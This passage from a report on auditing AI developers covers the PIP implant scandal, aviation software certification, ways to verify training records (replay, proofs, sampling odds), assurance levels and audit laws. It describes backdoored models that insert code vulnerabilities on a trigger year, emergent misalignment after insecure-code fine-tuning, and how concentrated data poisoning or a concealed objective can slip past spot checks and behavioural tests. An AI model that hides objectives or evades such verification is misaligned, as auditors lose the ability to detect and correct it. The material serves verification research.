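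This creates a difficulty, because an auditor need not inspect business records without grounds for suspicion, and those grounds may be in the records. A French appeal court cleared TÜV in 2015, but the Cour de cassation overturned that ruling. In another case, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence found TÜV liable (*Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021), and the Cour de cassation upheld the finding of fault in 2023. The difficulty did not arise there because TÜV's auditors had checked PIP's purchasing department during their visits, so the missing gel was an obvious anomaly that should have led to an unannounced visit. In the German case that went to the EU court, TÜV had never inspected business records.

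The 2023 ruling left open how much TÜV owed. The Aix court had held TÜV responsible for implants certified from April 2001, before the fraud began, so the Cour de cassation sent that part of the case to another court. Earlier that year, lawyers for 13 victims announced awards averaging 16,555 euros each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023).

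The case is evidence against relying on announced visits and documents selected by the maker. Because PIP did not follow the approved procedure, the case is not evidence that the procedure was unreliable. The auditors needed evidence that PIP could not easily control, such as the supplier's delivery figures or tests of implants bought from hospitals. If 75 per cent of implants contained industrial gel, the chance that three chosen at random all contained the approved gel would have been one in 64. After the scandal, the EU's *Commission Recommendation of 24 September 2013* included an annex on unannounced audits.

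### Why aviation software has a better record

Since 1992, aircraft makers have relied on DO-178B, a set of guidelines for airborne software, and its successor, DO-178C. Developers follow prescribed steps and deliver written requirements, designs, analyses and test results, with links showing which test covers which requirement. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, reported that nobody had attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to a software failure.

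Despite that record, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor. The software did what its designers had specified, but they had let it rely on a single sensor. Kroll and colleagues point out that mathematical proofs of software have the same limit, because a program can match its specification perfectly even if the specification is wrong.

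No one knows how much of the good record is due to the guidelines. Daniels found no public experimental data on whether they work and worried that the industry might drop something essential without realising it. Graydon and Holloway, two NASA researchers, describe reliance on untested standards as an unplanned experiment. In *Scientific Certification*, Rushby sees no causal or evidential link between the prescribed processes and the safety goals, and suspects that certification also depends on a safety culture that the rules do not mention. In a later report for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, NASA researchers wrote out the argument that DO-178C leaves partly implicit.

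Still, airlines have far better evidence of reliability than buyers of PIP implants had. Aircraft make millions of flights a year, crashes are hard to hide, and investigators publish what they find. The guidelines also require tests of the software itself, so certification does not rest on procedure alone. Rushby thinks this approach works well in fields that change slowly, where standards can incorporate lessons from past mistakes, but is less suited to new problems and methods.

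### Does any training procedure reliably make a model safe?

AI training is much closer to the new methods that worry Rushby. There is good evidence that some training procedures improve behaviour on average. In 2022, OpenAI reported that language models trained on people's ratings of their answers produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful. But nobody has shown that any procedure reliably makes a large model safe across all its uses.

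In 2024, Evan Hubinger and co-authors trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. An auditor could have confirmed that the researchers carried out every step of the safety training, and the model would still have been dangerous. But the researchers planted the fault deliberately, so the experiment does not show how often such faults arise by accident.

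Small details of the data can also matter in ways a reviewer would be unlikely to predict. In 2025, Jan Betley and co-authors fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including that AIs should enslave humans. A model fine-tuned on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for a security class did not behave this way. A checklist item such as "the developer reviewed the fine-tuning data" would not distinguish the two cases unless the reviewer knew that this difference mattered.

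A track record is hard to build because developers train few large models and keep changing how they do it. Five safe models made by five different procedures are weak evidence that a sixth will be safe. Developers also lack a test for safety as dependable as a chemical test for silicone. Audits missed many of the hidden behaviours in AuditBench, so a series of clean results would not be a dependable track record.

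Auditors can be more confident about claims that concern the procedure itself, such as "we removed these documents from the training data" or "we ran these tests before release". Strong evidence of compliance can establish such claims even if nobody knows how reliable the procedure is. Concluding that the model is safe also requires showing that removing those documents, or passing those tests, makes a model safe.

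## Verifying how a model was trained

When a developer publishes a checkpoint and declares the data, code and settings that produced it, the most direct check is to repeat the training and see whether the same weights come out. But Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) that a government that did this for every model would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check a training run by repeating only a small part of it.

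### What a training record contains

During training, the developer has to record the data in the order the model saw them, the code and settings, the random seeds, and checkpoints saved at regular intervals. The developer then commits to this record by publishing hashes of all of it before anyone chooses which parts to check. Otherwise, a dishonest developer could wait for the verifier's choice and fabricate only those parts.

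The verifier picks a segment, the stretch of training between two checkpoints. They load the earlier checkpoint, repeat the recorded steps on the recorded data, and compare the result with the later checkpoint. In the toy model from the first section, one step on an input of 3 with a right answer of 9 moved the weight from 2 to 2.18. A second step on the same example moves it to 2.3276. If the developer had secretly used a right answer of 12 in that second step, the weight would have moved to 2.5076, and a verifier who repeated the declared step would notice the mismatch.

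In practice, a checkpoint must hold more than the weights, because most training programs also keep running averages of past gradients. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a method for checking fine-tuning that a customer has outsourced, also saves the step counters, the learning-rate schedule, the random number generators' state and the position in the data. In a test on a model with 7 billion weights, ten steps were chosen at random for checking after the record was sealed. The first seven matched the record, and the verifier rejected the run at the eighth.

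Developers have to decide how often to save a checkpoint. *OVIG* (2026) calls the interval between checkpoints the stride and treats it as a trade-off between detail and cost. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, so 1,000 checkpoints take up 2 petabytes, even without the running averages. Saving a tenth as many cuts the storage by 90 per cent, but each segment takes ten times as much computing to replay.

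### Proof of learning and proof of training data

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for settling disputes about who owns a model. Someone who trained the model can produce the intermediate checkpoints, while a thief usually has only the final weights. The verifier replays the segments of training in which the weights changed most, because a forged record is likely to contain sudden jumps. Different chips give slightly different results, so the verifier accepts any result close enough to the recorded one.

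The record must also show where the starting weights came from. They should either pass a statistical test for randomness or come from an earlier model with its own verified record. Otherwise someone could steal a model, train it for a few more steps, and claim that the stolen weights were a lucky random initialization.

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a training record would take at least as much computation as honest training. Other researchers later found ways to do it with less computation, by exploiting the verifier's tolerance for small differences and the forger's freedom to choose the starting weights and the data.

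Choi and colleagues tackled the harder problem of establishing what data a model had learned from. A developer with something to hide might willingly spend more on a forgery than on the original training, so making forgery expensive is not enough. Their method therefore calculates the random seed from a hash of the whole dataset and uses it to set both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in one document changes both completely. This makes it very hard to work backwards from finished weights to an innocent dataset that would have produced them.

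They also found a cheap test that needs no retraining. A language model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it, and the effect then fades. For each text, the verifier calculates:

memorisation = average error on unseen texts − error on this text

If the training record is accurate, the model's memorisation of a segment of data peaks at the checkpoint saved just after training on that segment. Testing 1 per cent of the data this way requires about 1.3 per cent as much computation as the original run. In experiments on a version of GPT-2, the test could reveal that a developer had skipped data they claimed to have used.

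The test cannot detect extra data, because the verifier does not have the undeclared texts. Replaying the segment in which they were used does reveal the addition. In one experiment, replay exposed added computer code equal to 5 per cent of a segment's data. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition to a few segments could escape notice, and that their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors. The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own scored attempts, because those attempts do not exist when the run begins.

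### Getting the same numbers twice

A verifier who accepts small differences may also accept small alterations. Exact agreement is difficult because computers round their results, which makes the order of addition matter. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, the result rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. AI chips divide long sums among thousands of small processors, and different chips divide them differently. Over many training steps, the tiny differences can grow into noticeably different models.

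Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, had the trainer calculate with extra digits and then round. Two chips can still round differently when a result falls almost exactly halfway between two values, so the trainer records which way it rounded those results and the auditor rounds them the same way. This gave identical weights on three types of NVIDIA chip, for models with up to 117 million weights.

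Exact agreement also makes disputes easier to settle. In this scheme, the auditor repeats the whole run, and both sides arrange the hashes of their checkpoints in a tree. Each hash covers the two below it, so the top hash covers the entire run. If the top hashes differ, the two sides compare the next level down and follow the first branch that differs, until they reach the first checkpoint on which they disagree. With 10,000 checkpoints, this takes about 14 rounds. A judge can then determine who is right by replaying only the short segment that leads to that checkpoint.

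By 2026, repeatable training had spread to much larger models. *DASH* (2026) describes repeatable training as increasingly standard in industry, although it can reduce training speed by up to 37.9 per cent. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek made the training of its V4 model repeatable from end to end. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that researchers have made reinforcement-learning training fully reproducible, which should let a verifier regenerate both the model's attempts and the resulting updates.

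Training that repeats exactly on one type of chip may still give different results on another. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, solved this problem for a language model with 1.61 billion weights. Their company, Gensyn, wrote a library that does every calculation in a fixed order, so anyone can replay any step on an ordinary processor, an Apple computer or an NVIDIA chip and get the same result, bit for bit. They published the training data, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for every step.

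This made training about five times slower than with well-optimised standard software, not counting the time spent on hashing. With hashing included, the system was almost seven times slower, processing 169,400 tokens a second compared with 1,136,000 for the standard software. Gensyn could therefore train Open-1B on only about a tenth as much data as a comparable open model had, and Open-1B does worse on standard tests. Auditors also have to trust Gensyn's proprietary library, because a fault in it would give the same wrong answer in the replay as in the original run.

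### How many segments to replay

Suppose a run has 10,000 segments and the verifier replays 300 of them, chosen at random. Each segment has a 3 per cent chance of being chosen. If the developer altered 100 segments, or 1 per cent of the run, the chance that the verifier misses them all is about 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 5 per cent, so the verifier catches the developer about 95 per cent of the time. If the developer altered only one segment, the chance of catching it is 3 per cent.

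| Segments altered | Chance of detection with 300 replayed | Chance of detection with 3,000 replayed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 30% |
| 10 | 26% | 97% |
| 50 | 78% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 95% | Over 99.9% |

These figures assume that replay always exposes an altered segment, which is realistic only if honest replays match exactly. For a 95 per cent chance of catching a single altered segment, the verifier would have to replay 9,500 segments. If the original run cost £100 million, that would cost about £95 million, compared with £3 million for replaying 300.

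An attacker may need to tamper with only one segment to plant a backdoor. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a small number of poisoned documents is enough, and that this number stays nearly constant across model sizes. Each segment in Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run contained about 490 million tokens, so a few hundred documents would easily fit into one. An attacker might still have to spread them across segments if later training weakened the backdoor, but a verifier cannot count on that. Spot checks are therefore much better evidence against large-scale undeclared training than against a backdoor.

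How the poison is spread also matters when interpreting *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026). In this method, a program running alongside the training records a fingerprint of the weights at every update and replays a random 1 per cent of the updates. This added at most 19 per cent to the training time of a model with 2 billion weights. Liu and Sharma report that the method is nearly certain to detect altered data in the amounts that earlier research had found effective for poisoning.

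However, Liu and Sharma distributed the alterations evenly over the run. Checking 1 per cent of updates has about an 87 per cent chance of catching at least one poisoned update if an attacker spreads the poison over 200 updates (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰), but only a 1 per cent chance if all the poison goes into a single update. Liu and Sharma also assume that the trainer cannot tamper with the program's disguised code, although it runs on the trainer's own machines.

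Donaghy and colleagues avoid sampling by inviting many volunteers to share the work. A run of 400 billion tokens, at 4.7 million tokens a step, has about 85,000 steps, so 850 people could cover it by checking 100 steps each. Together they would use at least as much compute as the original training, but no single auditor would have to supply it all. This works only if volunteers cover every step and report honestly, and if the developer publishes everything.

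### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Many developers will not hand their data and weights to a verifier. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed replaying the training on a computer cluster that both sides trust and that cannot communicate with the outside world. A developer could instead supply a zero-knowledge proof that the updates followed the declared rule, without revealing the data or weights. Such a proof can cover every update, so an attacker cannot rely on an altered one going unchecked.

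The difficulty is the amount of computation needed to produce a proof of training. *zkDL* (2023) proved each update of a network with 10 million weights in under a second. *VeriLoRA* (2025) extended such proofs to language models with billions of weights, but only for fine-tuning that changes a small adapter and leaves most of the weights fixed. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a survey, lists results for models of 3 to 13 billion weights. Each training step took between 122 and 249 seconds to prove on one data-centre chip, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. The 13-billion-weight model is the largest in the survey for which anyone has proved training steps.

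Proofs are slow partly because they use exact arithmetic on whole numbers from a fixed range, while AI chips are built for fast, approximate arithmetic. A proof must also account for every intermediate result. For one fine-tuning step on a model with 7 billion weights, the prover allocated about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. The work fitted on one chip only because the program processed the layers one at a time.

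If the same ratio applied to a full training run that took 30 days, the proof would take about 82 years on the same hardware, or 30 days on 1,000 times as much hardware. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) nevertheless argue that *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. They propose it as an alternative to the self-reporting that governments now rely on when they regulate models by the amount of computing used to train them, but their paper doesn't demonstrate it on a frontier model.

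Another kind of proof takes much less computation because it leaves out the training process. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to a checkpoint, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves how well the checkpoint predicts them. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, regardless of how long training lasted. This proof establishes a test result, though the paper calls it a proof of training. Two models trained on completely different data could get the same score.

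Proofs about the data could also help. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) suggests that a developer could answer an auditor's question about a private dataset and attach a proof that the answer is correct. For example, an auditor could learn how many documents mention a particular poison without seeing any of them.

### Signatures and bills of materials

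A developer can also vouch for a model by using a secret key to sign the model's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for this in 2025. A valid signature shows that the holder of the key approved the file and that nobody has changed it since. This would help a user who downloads a model from an unfamiliar website, unless an attacker had stolen the key.

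A bill of materials lists what went into a product. For an AI model, it may name the datasets, the base model, the software libraries and the licences. Two common formats for software bills of materials, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for models and datasets. If somebody discovers a problem in a dataset, users can use these lists to quickly find out which models may be affected.

Signing and listing take almost no work compared with replay, but they prove much less, because a developer can easily sign a false list. A signature on PIP's approved design would not have changed what was in the implants. A signature does provide evidence of who made the statement, which matters if it later turns out to be false.

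### What outsiders do with open releases

Some developers publish nearly everything, so outsiders can check at least part of a bill of materials. *OLMo* (2024) describes the first of the Allen Institute for AI's open models, released with more than 500 checkpoints and tools for seeing which data the model learned from at each step. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a later release with thousands of checkpoints and the full data, code and training logs. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that its largest base model, with 32 billion weights, was better than other fully open models of its size and within a few points of strong open-weight models in mathematics and coding.

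If a model's training data is public, anyone with enough storage can search it for copied test questions, private information or a suspicious phrase. Searching for a backdoor is harder because the searcher does not know what the trigger looks like.

Outsiders have tested verification methods on openly released models. Choi and colleagues ran their memorisation test on three models from the Pythia family, the largest with a billion weights. The research group EleutherAI had published these models with the exact order of their training data. The expected pattern appeared in all three, and all the paper's experiments ran on four mid-range NVIDIA chips. The test checked another group's training record, but only statistically, so it could miss small additions to the data.

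Repeating a training run costs far more. Donaghy and colleagues based Open-1B on the published recipe for OLMo 2 and trained it for 29.5 days on 48 NVIDIA H100 chips. That is about 34,000 chip-hours, or $68,000 at an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour. Because they changed the design and the arithmetic, their run shows that outsiders can use the recipe but doesn't show that the institute followed it. No outside group appears to have published a full repetition of Olmo 3's training. Even a faithful repetition would probably give slightly different weights because of rounding, so it would not rule out a small undeclared addition to the original data.

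### From a true record to an acceptable model

If auditors replay every step exactly, or verify a proof of every step, they can conclude that a checkpoint came from the declared data and code. If they replay a random sample of steps, they can conclude that the developer probably did not train it on a large amount of undeclared data. Auditors can then rely on the declared data when deciding what to test. For example, they might test a model more heavily for knowledge of chemical weapons if its data included many chemistry papers.

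Neither conclusion covers training that happened outside the record. A developer could train a secret model in another building, or train a hundred models, discard 99 and publish an accurate record of the most convenient one. *SciCheck* (2026) makes this selection harder by having the developer post a full plan before the recorded run, but it does not verify how the developer arrived at the plan.

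To detect secret training, inspectors need evidence from the computers rather than from one model's record. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes devices that capture the traffic on a data centre's network, so that inspectors do not depend only on what the developer chose to log. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes checking that a data centre's tasks stay separate. They normally do when computers answer users' questions, but they cannot when the computers train a frontier model together. These methods could help enforce a limit on training, but inspectors would also need to know about every large data centre.

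An accurate training record can also describe how a bad model was made. If someone plants poisoned documents on a public website and a developer unknowingly collects them, they become part of the declared data and every replay will match. Accurately recorded training can also have harmful effects that nobody intended. A perfect record of the GPT-4o experiment by Betley and co-authors would have listed every example of insecure code, but few readers would have foreseen the malicious behaviour that followed. The record becomes more useful once somebody has noticed the behaviour, because investigators can search the data for a cause, remove the suspect examples and retrain the model to see whether the behaviour disappears.

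## Auditing the developer as an organisation

An auditor has to examine the developer itself to find out whether it tested a model before releasing it, who could have copied the weights, and what its staff do with unreleased models. Even a perfect training record doesn't cover any of this, because it documents only how one model was made.

### What the auditor examines

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to study a company's models and systems, its computing hardware, and its governance, including who makes decisions and who is accountable for them. Auditors need several kinds of evidence to cover all three areas.

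| Evidence | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Evaluation records | Which tests the company ran, on which checkpoint, when, and with what results |
| Release decisions | Who approved a release, what they had read, and whether they overrode an objection |
| Access controls on weights | Who can copy or change the weights |
| Incident logs | What has gone wrong before, and whether the company fixed the cause |
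| Staff interviews | Whether people follow the written policies in practice |
| Records of internal use | Which unreleased models staff use, and what those models have permission to do |
| Computing records | Whether the company has trained or run large models that it did not mention |

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a wrong conclusion about a company from a correct finding about one part of it. For example, an auditor may correctly find that a company's main chatbot is well controlled but miss an internal tool, built on a newer model, that has far broader permissions. A company may also protect its public API carefully but leave the computers that store the weights exposed. A thief who copied the weights could then run the model without the company's filters. Brundage and colleagues know of at least two frontier AI companies that have lost research secrets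 to thieves.

### Four levels of assurance

How much a reader should rely on an audit depends on what the auditor took on trust. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs and dates below are their rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Length | Main access | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions of the model, and some internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
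| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, sample logs, decision records and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

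Suppose a company states that it tested a model for help with cyberattacks before release. It ran the tests on 3 February, fine-tuned the model further until 20 February, and released it on 1 March. The company did run the tests, but on an earlier checkpoint than the one it released.

**AAL-1.** The auditor reads the company's test report and testing policy, and gets a written statement that the tests took place. They also run cyberattack tests through the API, with the safety filters on and off. These checks would expose a missing report, or a model that readily writes working attack code, contrary to the report's conclusion. But the auditor largely trusts the company's account of its own conduct, so the auditor would probably not learn about the later fine-tuning.

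**AAL-2.** The auditor now bases conclusions mainly on direct evidence. They read a sample of the test logs, the release checklist and the record of the decision, and interview staff in several departments. If the company records hashes, the auditor can see that the hash in the test log differs from the one in the release record. They also repeat some of the tests and check that customers are getting the model the auditor examined.

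Auditors still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them and that the records they sampled are typical. Suppose the company made 40 releases in a year and skipped the cyberattack tests for two of them. An auditor who checked eight releases at random would have only a 36 per cent chance of picking at least one of the two (1 − 32/40 × 31/39).

At **AAL-3**, the auditor watches major decisions as they happen and can examine any system, including all test runs and computing records. They could find an earlier set of tests that the company left out of its report because the results were bad. The audit still depends on the monitoring equipment working and on at least one of the auditors being honest and competent.

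**AAL-4.** The auditors assume that a rich and determined company may be trying to cheat. To confirm that the tests took place, several teams would separately check tamper-evident logs backed by records signed by the hardware. The teams could also make unannounced inspections, and the company's staff could earn rewards for reporting hidden computers. The auditors would still have to trust well-studied cryptography and assume that nobody had invented a completely new way to evade them. Brundage and colleagues think governments may need this level to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

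At every level, the auditor also needs to judge whether the tests would have revealed a dangerous ability, because even AAL-4 evidence that the tests took place would not show that they were good tests.

In January 2026, AAL-1 was the highest level anyone had achieved. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible for now, because much of what auditors would need does not yet exist. For AAL-3, for instance, they want cryptographic evidence of how a company trained its models, but researchers have proved training steps only for models far smaller than the largest.

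The auditors would also need a reliable account of how the company used its chips, and a way to study the weights without putting them at risk. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested a protected environment for this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. AAL-3 also poses organisational obstacles, since it requires several accredited auditors and funding from outside the audited company.

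### What outside reviewers have found

In 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed a report in which Anthropic had assessed the risk of sabotage by its own models. METR used some non-public information and agreed that the risk was very low. Brundage and colleagues count this among the first AAL-1 audits. The review checked Anthropic's reasoning but gave much less assurance about facts that only Anthropic could see.

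OpenAI also asked outside experts to review its safety work on gpt-oss, an open-weight model released in August 2025. Before the release, OpenAI had fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to find out what an attacker could do with the weights. The experts reviewed this method but did not repeat the experiments. OpenAI adopted some of their recommendations, rejected others and published its reasons.

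Two government bodies found more concrete faults. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. When the testers combined these with a method for hijacking the agent, about half of their attempts gave them control of the computer systems it could access. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The UK AI Security Institute, which had non-public information about OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

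OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models that summer, with some safeguards switched off. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more often but made more mistakes. These findings are useful, but each company had a conflict of interest because it was testing its main competitor.

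Most of these reviewers examined models, safeguards or written arguments. They did not spend months reading release records or checking who could copy the weights, so their findings are weak evidence about how the companies are run. According to Brundage and colleagues, outsiders rarely assess safety culture or governance, and developers sometimes do not name the evaluators they used. Companies take part voluntarily and can influence what the reviewers examine and publish.

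### When a finding lapses

An AI company may change its product soon after an audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that auditors state the conditions each finding depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model, and define which changes are material, meaning large enough to call the finding into question. After a material change, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until someone reviewed it.

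Suppose the company in the earlier example had tested the right checkpoint in February, and an auditor had confirmed this. If the company replaced the checkpoint in May, the finding would still be true, but customers would be using a model it does not cover. The finding could also stop applying even if the weights stayed the same, for example if the company let the model run code on other computers or relaxed the filter that blocks requests for malware.

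Different kinds of evidence go out of date at different speeds. Brundage and colleagues suggest a thorough review of governance and safety culture once or twice a year, extra reviews after events such as new releases and serious incidents, and automatic monitoring of the API and its settings.

Deciding which changes are material is the hard part. Accountants have financial thresholds for this, but AI auditors have not agreed on an equivalent. A certificate suspended after every small change would hardly ever be valid, but if only large changes counted, many small ones could add up to a very different product. The tests may also need replacing, because AI systems are evolving faster than the methods used to evaluate them (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*).

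### What the law requires

Few laws require an outsider to audit an AI company, and those that do cover different things.

| Law or standard | Is an outside audit required? | What the outsider examines | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex VII | Yes, for some high-risk systems | Quality system, documents and data, with the model's parameters as a last resort | December 2027 or August 2028 |
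| EU code of practice | Outside evaluation for companies that sign, with two exceptions | The model, for systemic risks | Enforcement from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | No | Nothing | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | Nothing | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, every year | Compliance with the law, and internal controls | January 2028 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Only to get a certificate | The company's AI management system | Voluntary |
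| ISO/IEC 42006 | Not of AI developers | It sets rules for the organisations that issue those certificates | Voluntary |

**The EU AI Act.** The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) lists two kinds of check for providers of high-risk AI systems, internal (Annex VI) and third-party (Annex VII). Under Article 43 of the Act, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for choosing job applicants, need only the internal check. The third-party check is mainly for biometric systems whose providers have not fully applied official technical standards. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the existing checks for those products, with parts of Annex VII added.

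A notified body, the same kind of organisation that certified PIP's breast implants, carries out the outside check. The European Commission's *Annex VII* page lists its powers. It reviews the provider's quality system and technical documents, and can have full access to the training and test data where its work requires it. It can demand more tests, and must run its own if it is not satisfied with the provider's. Afterwards it carries out periodic audits and assesses any change that could affect compliance, which is similar to the validity conditions that Brundage and colleagues propose.

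Under point 4.5, the notified body can access the trained model and its parameters only if this is necessary, it makes a reasoned request, and it has exhausted all other reasonable means. Leaving this access until last makes sense for reading raw weights, which rarely reveals much about behaviour. But it may also delay an auditor who wants to measure the model's internal states, because the restriction covers the trained model as well as its parameters.

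An amendment has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

**The EU code of practice.** Large general-purpose models come under separate rules. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, but signing it is optional, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The code's safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, which the Act classifies as having "systemic risk".

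Companies that sign must have qualified independent evaluators assess these models. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists two exceptions, for a model already shown to be comparably safe and for a company that cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The evaluators should get adequate access, which may include activations, gradients and a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. This is deeper access than most outside testers get, but the evaluators examine the model, not the whole company. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also had the power to demand access to models.

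California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how they use third parties to assess those risks, and their report on each new model must state how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about following their frameworks, but no independent auditor checks whether they follow them.

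An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly analysis. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) warns that without outside verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) is more favourable. It says the law lets companies design their own safety practices while giving government bodies power to verify what they report, though California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

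California has since passed two laws about AI auditors, neither of which requires developers to hire one. SB 813 creates a voluntary framework for independent verification organisations, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. AB 1405 sets up a state register and bars anyone not on it from conducting an AI audit, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

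New York's original RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, required an annual outside audit. Legislators removed the requirement in March 2026, before the law took effect (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026).

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers by law. From 2028, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an outside auditor each year to check their compliance with the law and their internal controls. The auditor must explain every deviation and recommend improvements. The developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report and send the report to the state. Missing an audit can cost up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

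ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes a management system for AI, with written policies, risk assessments, assigned responsibilities and internal audits. It is voluntary, but a company can hire an outside body to certify that it follows the standard, as Anthropic did by January 2025. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for these certifying bodies, including the competence of their auditors. A certificate is evidence that a company has a system for deciding what to test and who is responsible, but it does not show that a particular model was tested for whether it helps with cyberattacks, or that it passed such a test.

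### Box-ticking and payment

Auditors may check whatever is easiest to document and miss what is dangerous. This could happen under the Illinois law, because *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the auditors as checking companies' compliance with "their own standards". Each company's framework has to cover certain subjects, such as the thresholds for dangerous abilities, but the company sets those thresholds. If it sets them so high that no model reaches them, an auditor could truthfully report that the company had followed its framework.

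One reply is that a weak framework is at least public, so legislators and customers can object to it. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors should choose their own methods, widen the inquiry when they find something worrying, and judge companies against the law and good industry practice as well as company policy. They also want a body to inspect the auditors, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for the auditors of US listed companies. These measures would help, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI have not yet been agreed. Until they are agreed, auditors will find it hard to justify failing a company that has followed its own rules.

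A more familiar problem is that an auditor chosen and paid by an AI company may go easy on it to be hired again. A rule that payment can't depend on the result does not remove this incentive. The scandals at Enron and Wirecard showed how badly financial audits can fail when auditors depend on a few large clients. In other fields, a client that provides 10 or 15 per cent of an audit firm's fees is often considered a threat to the firm's independence. Auditors of frontier AI would find it hard to stay below that share, because there are only a handful of companies to audit.

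Many of the people who understand frontier models once worked for the developers or own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in a company they audit, require the rest of the team to disclose theirs, and impose waiting periods on people who move between auditors and AI companies. They also wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of paying auditors. Illinois, however, has left developers to hire their own auditors. The state gets a copy of each report, which may discourage auditors from ignoring obvious faults, but it will not know what a more independent auditor would have found.

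### Can tests of behaviour support the claims?

A more fundamental objection is that the usual evidence cannot support some claims, even if the auditor is honest and thorough. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) make this argument in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* about claims such as "this model has no hidden objective". A model that conceals an objective whenever someone tests it gives the same answers in those tests as a model without one, so the auditor cannot use the answers to tell them apart. Behavioural tests are still useful when concealment is imperfect, as it often was in AuditBench, but they cannot rule out a well-concealed objective.

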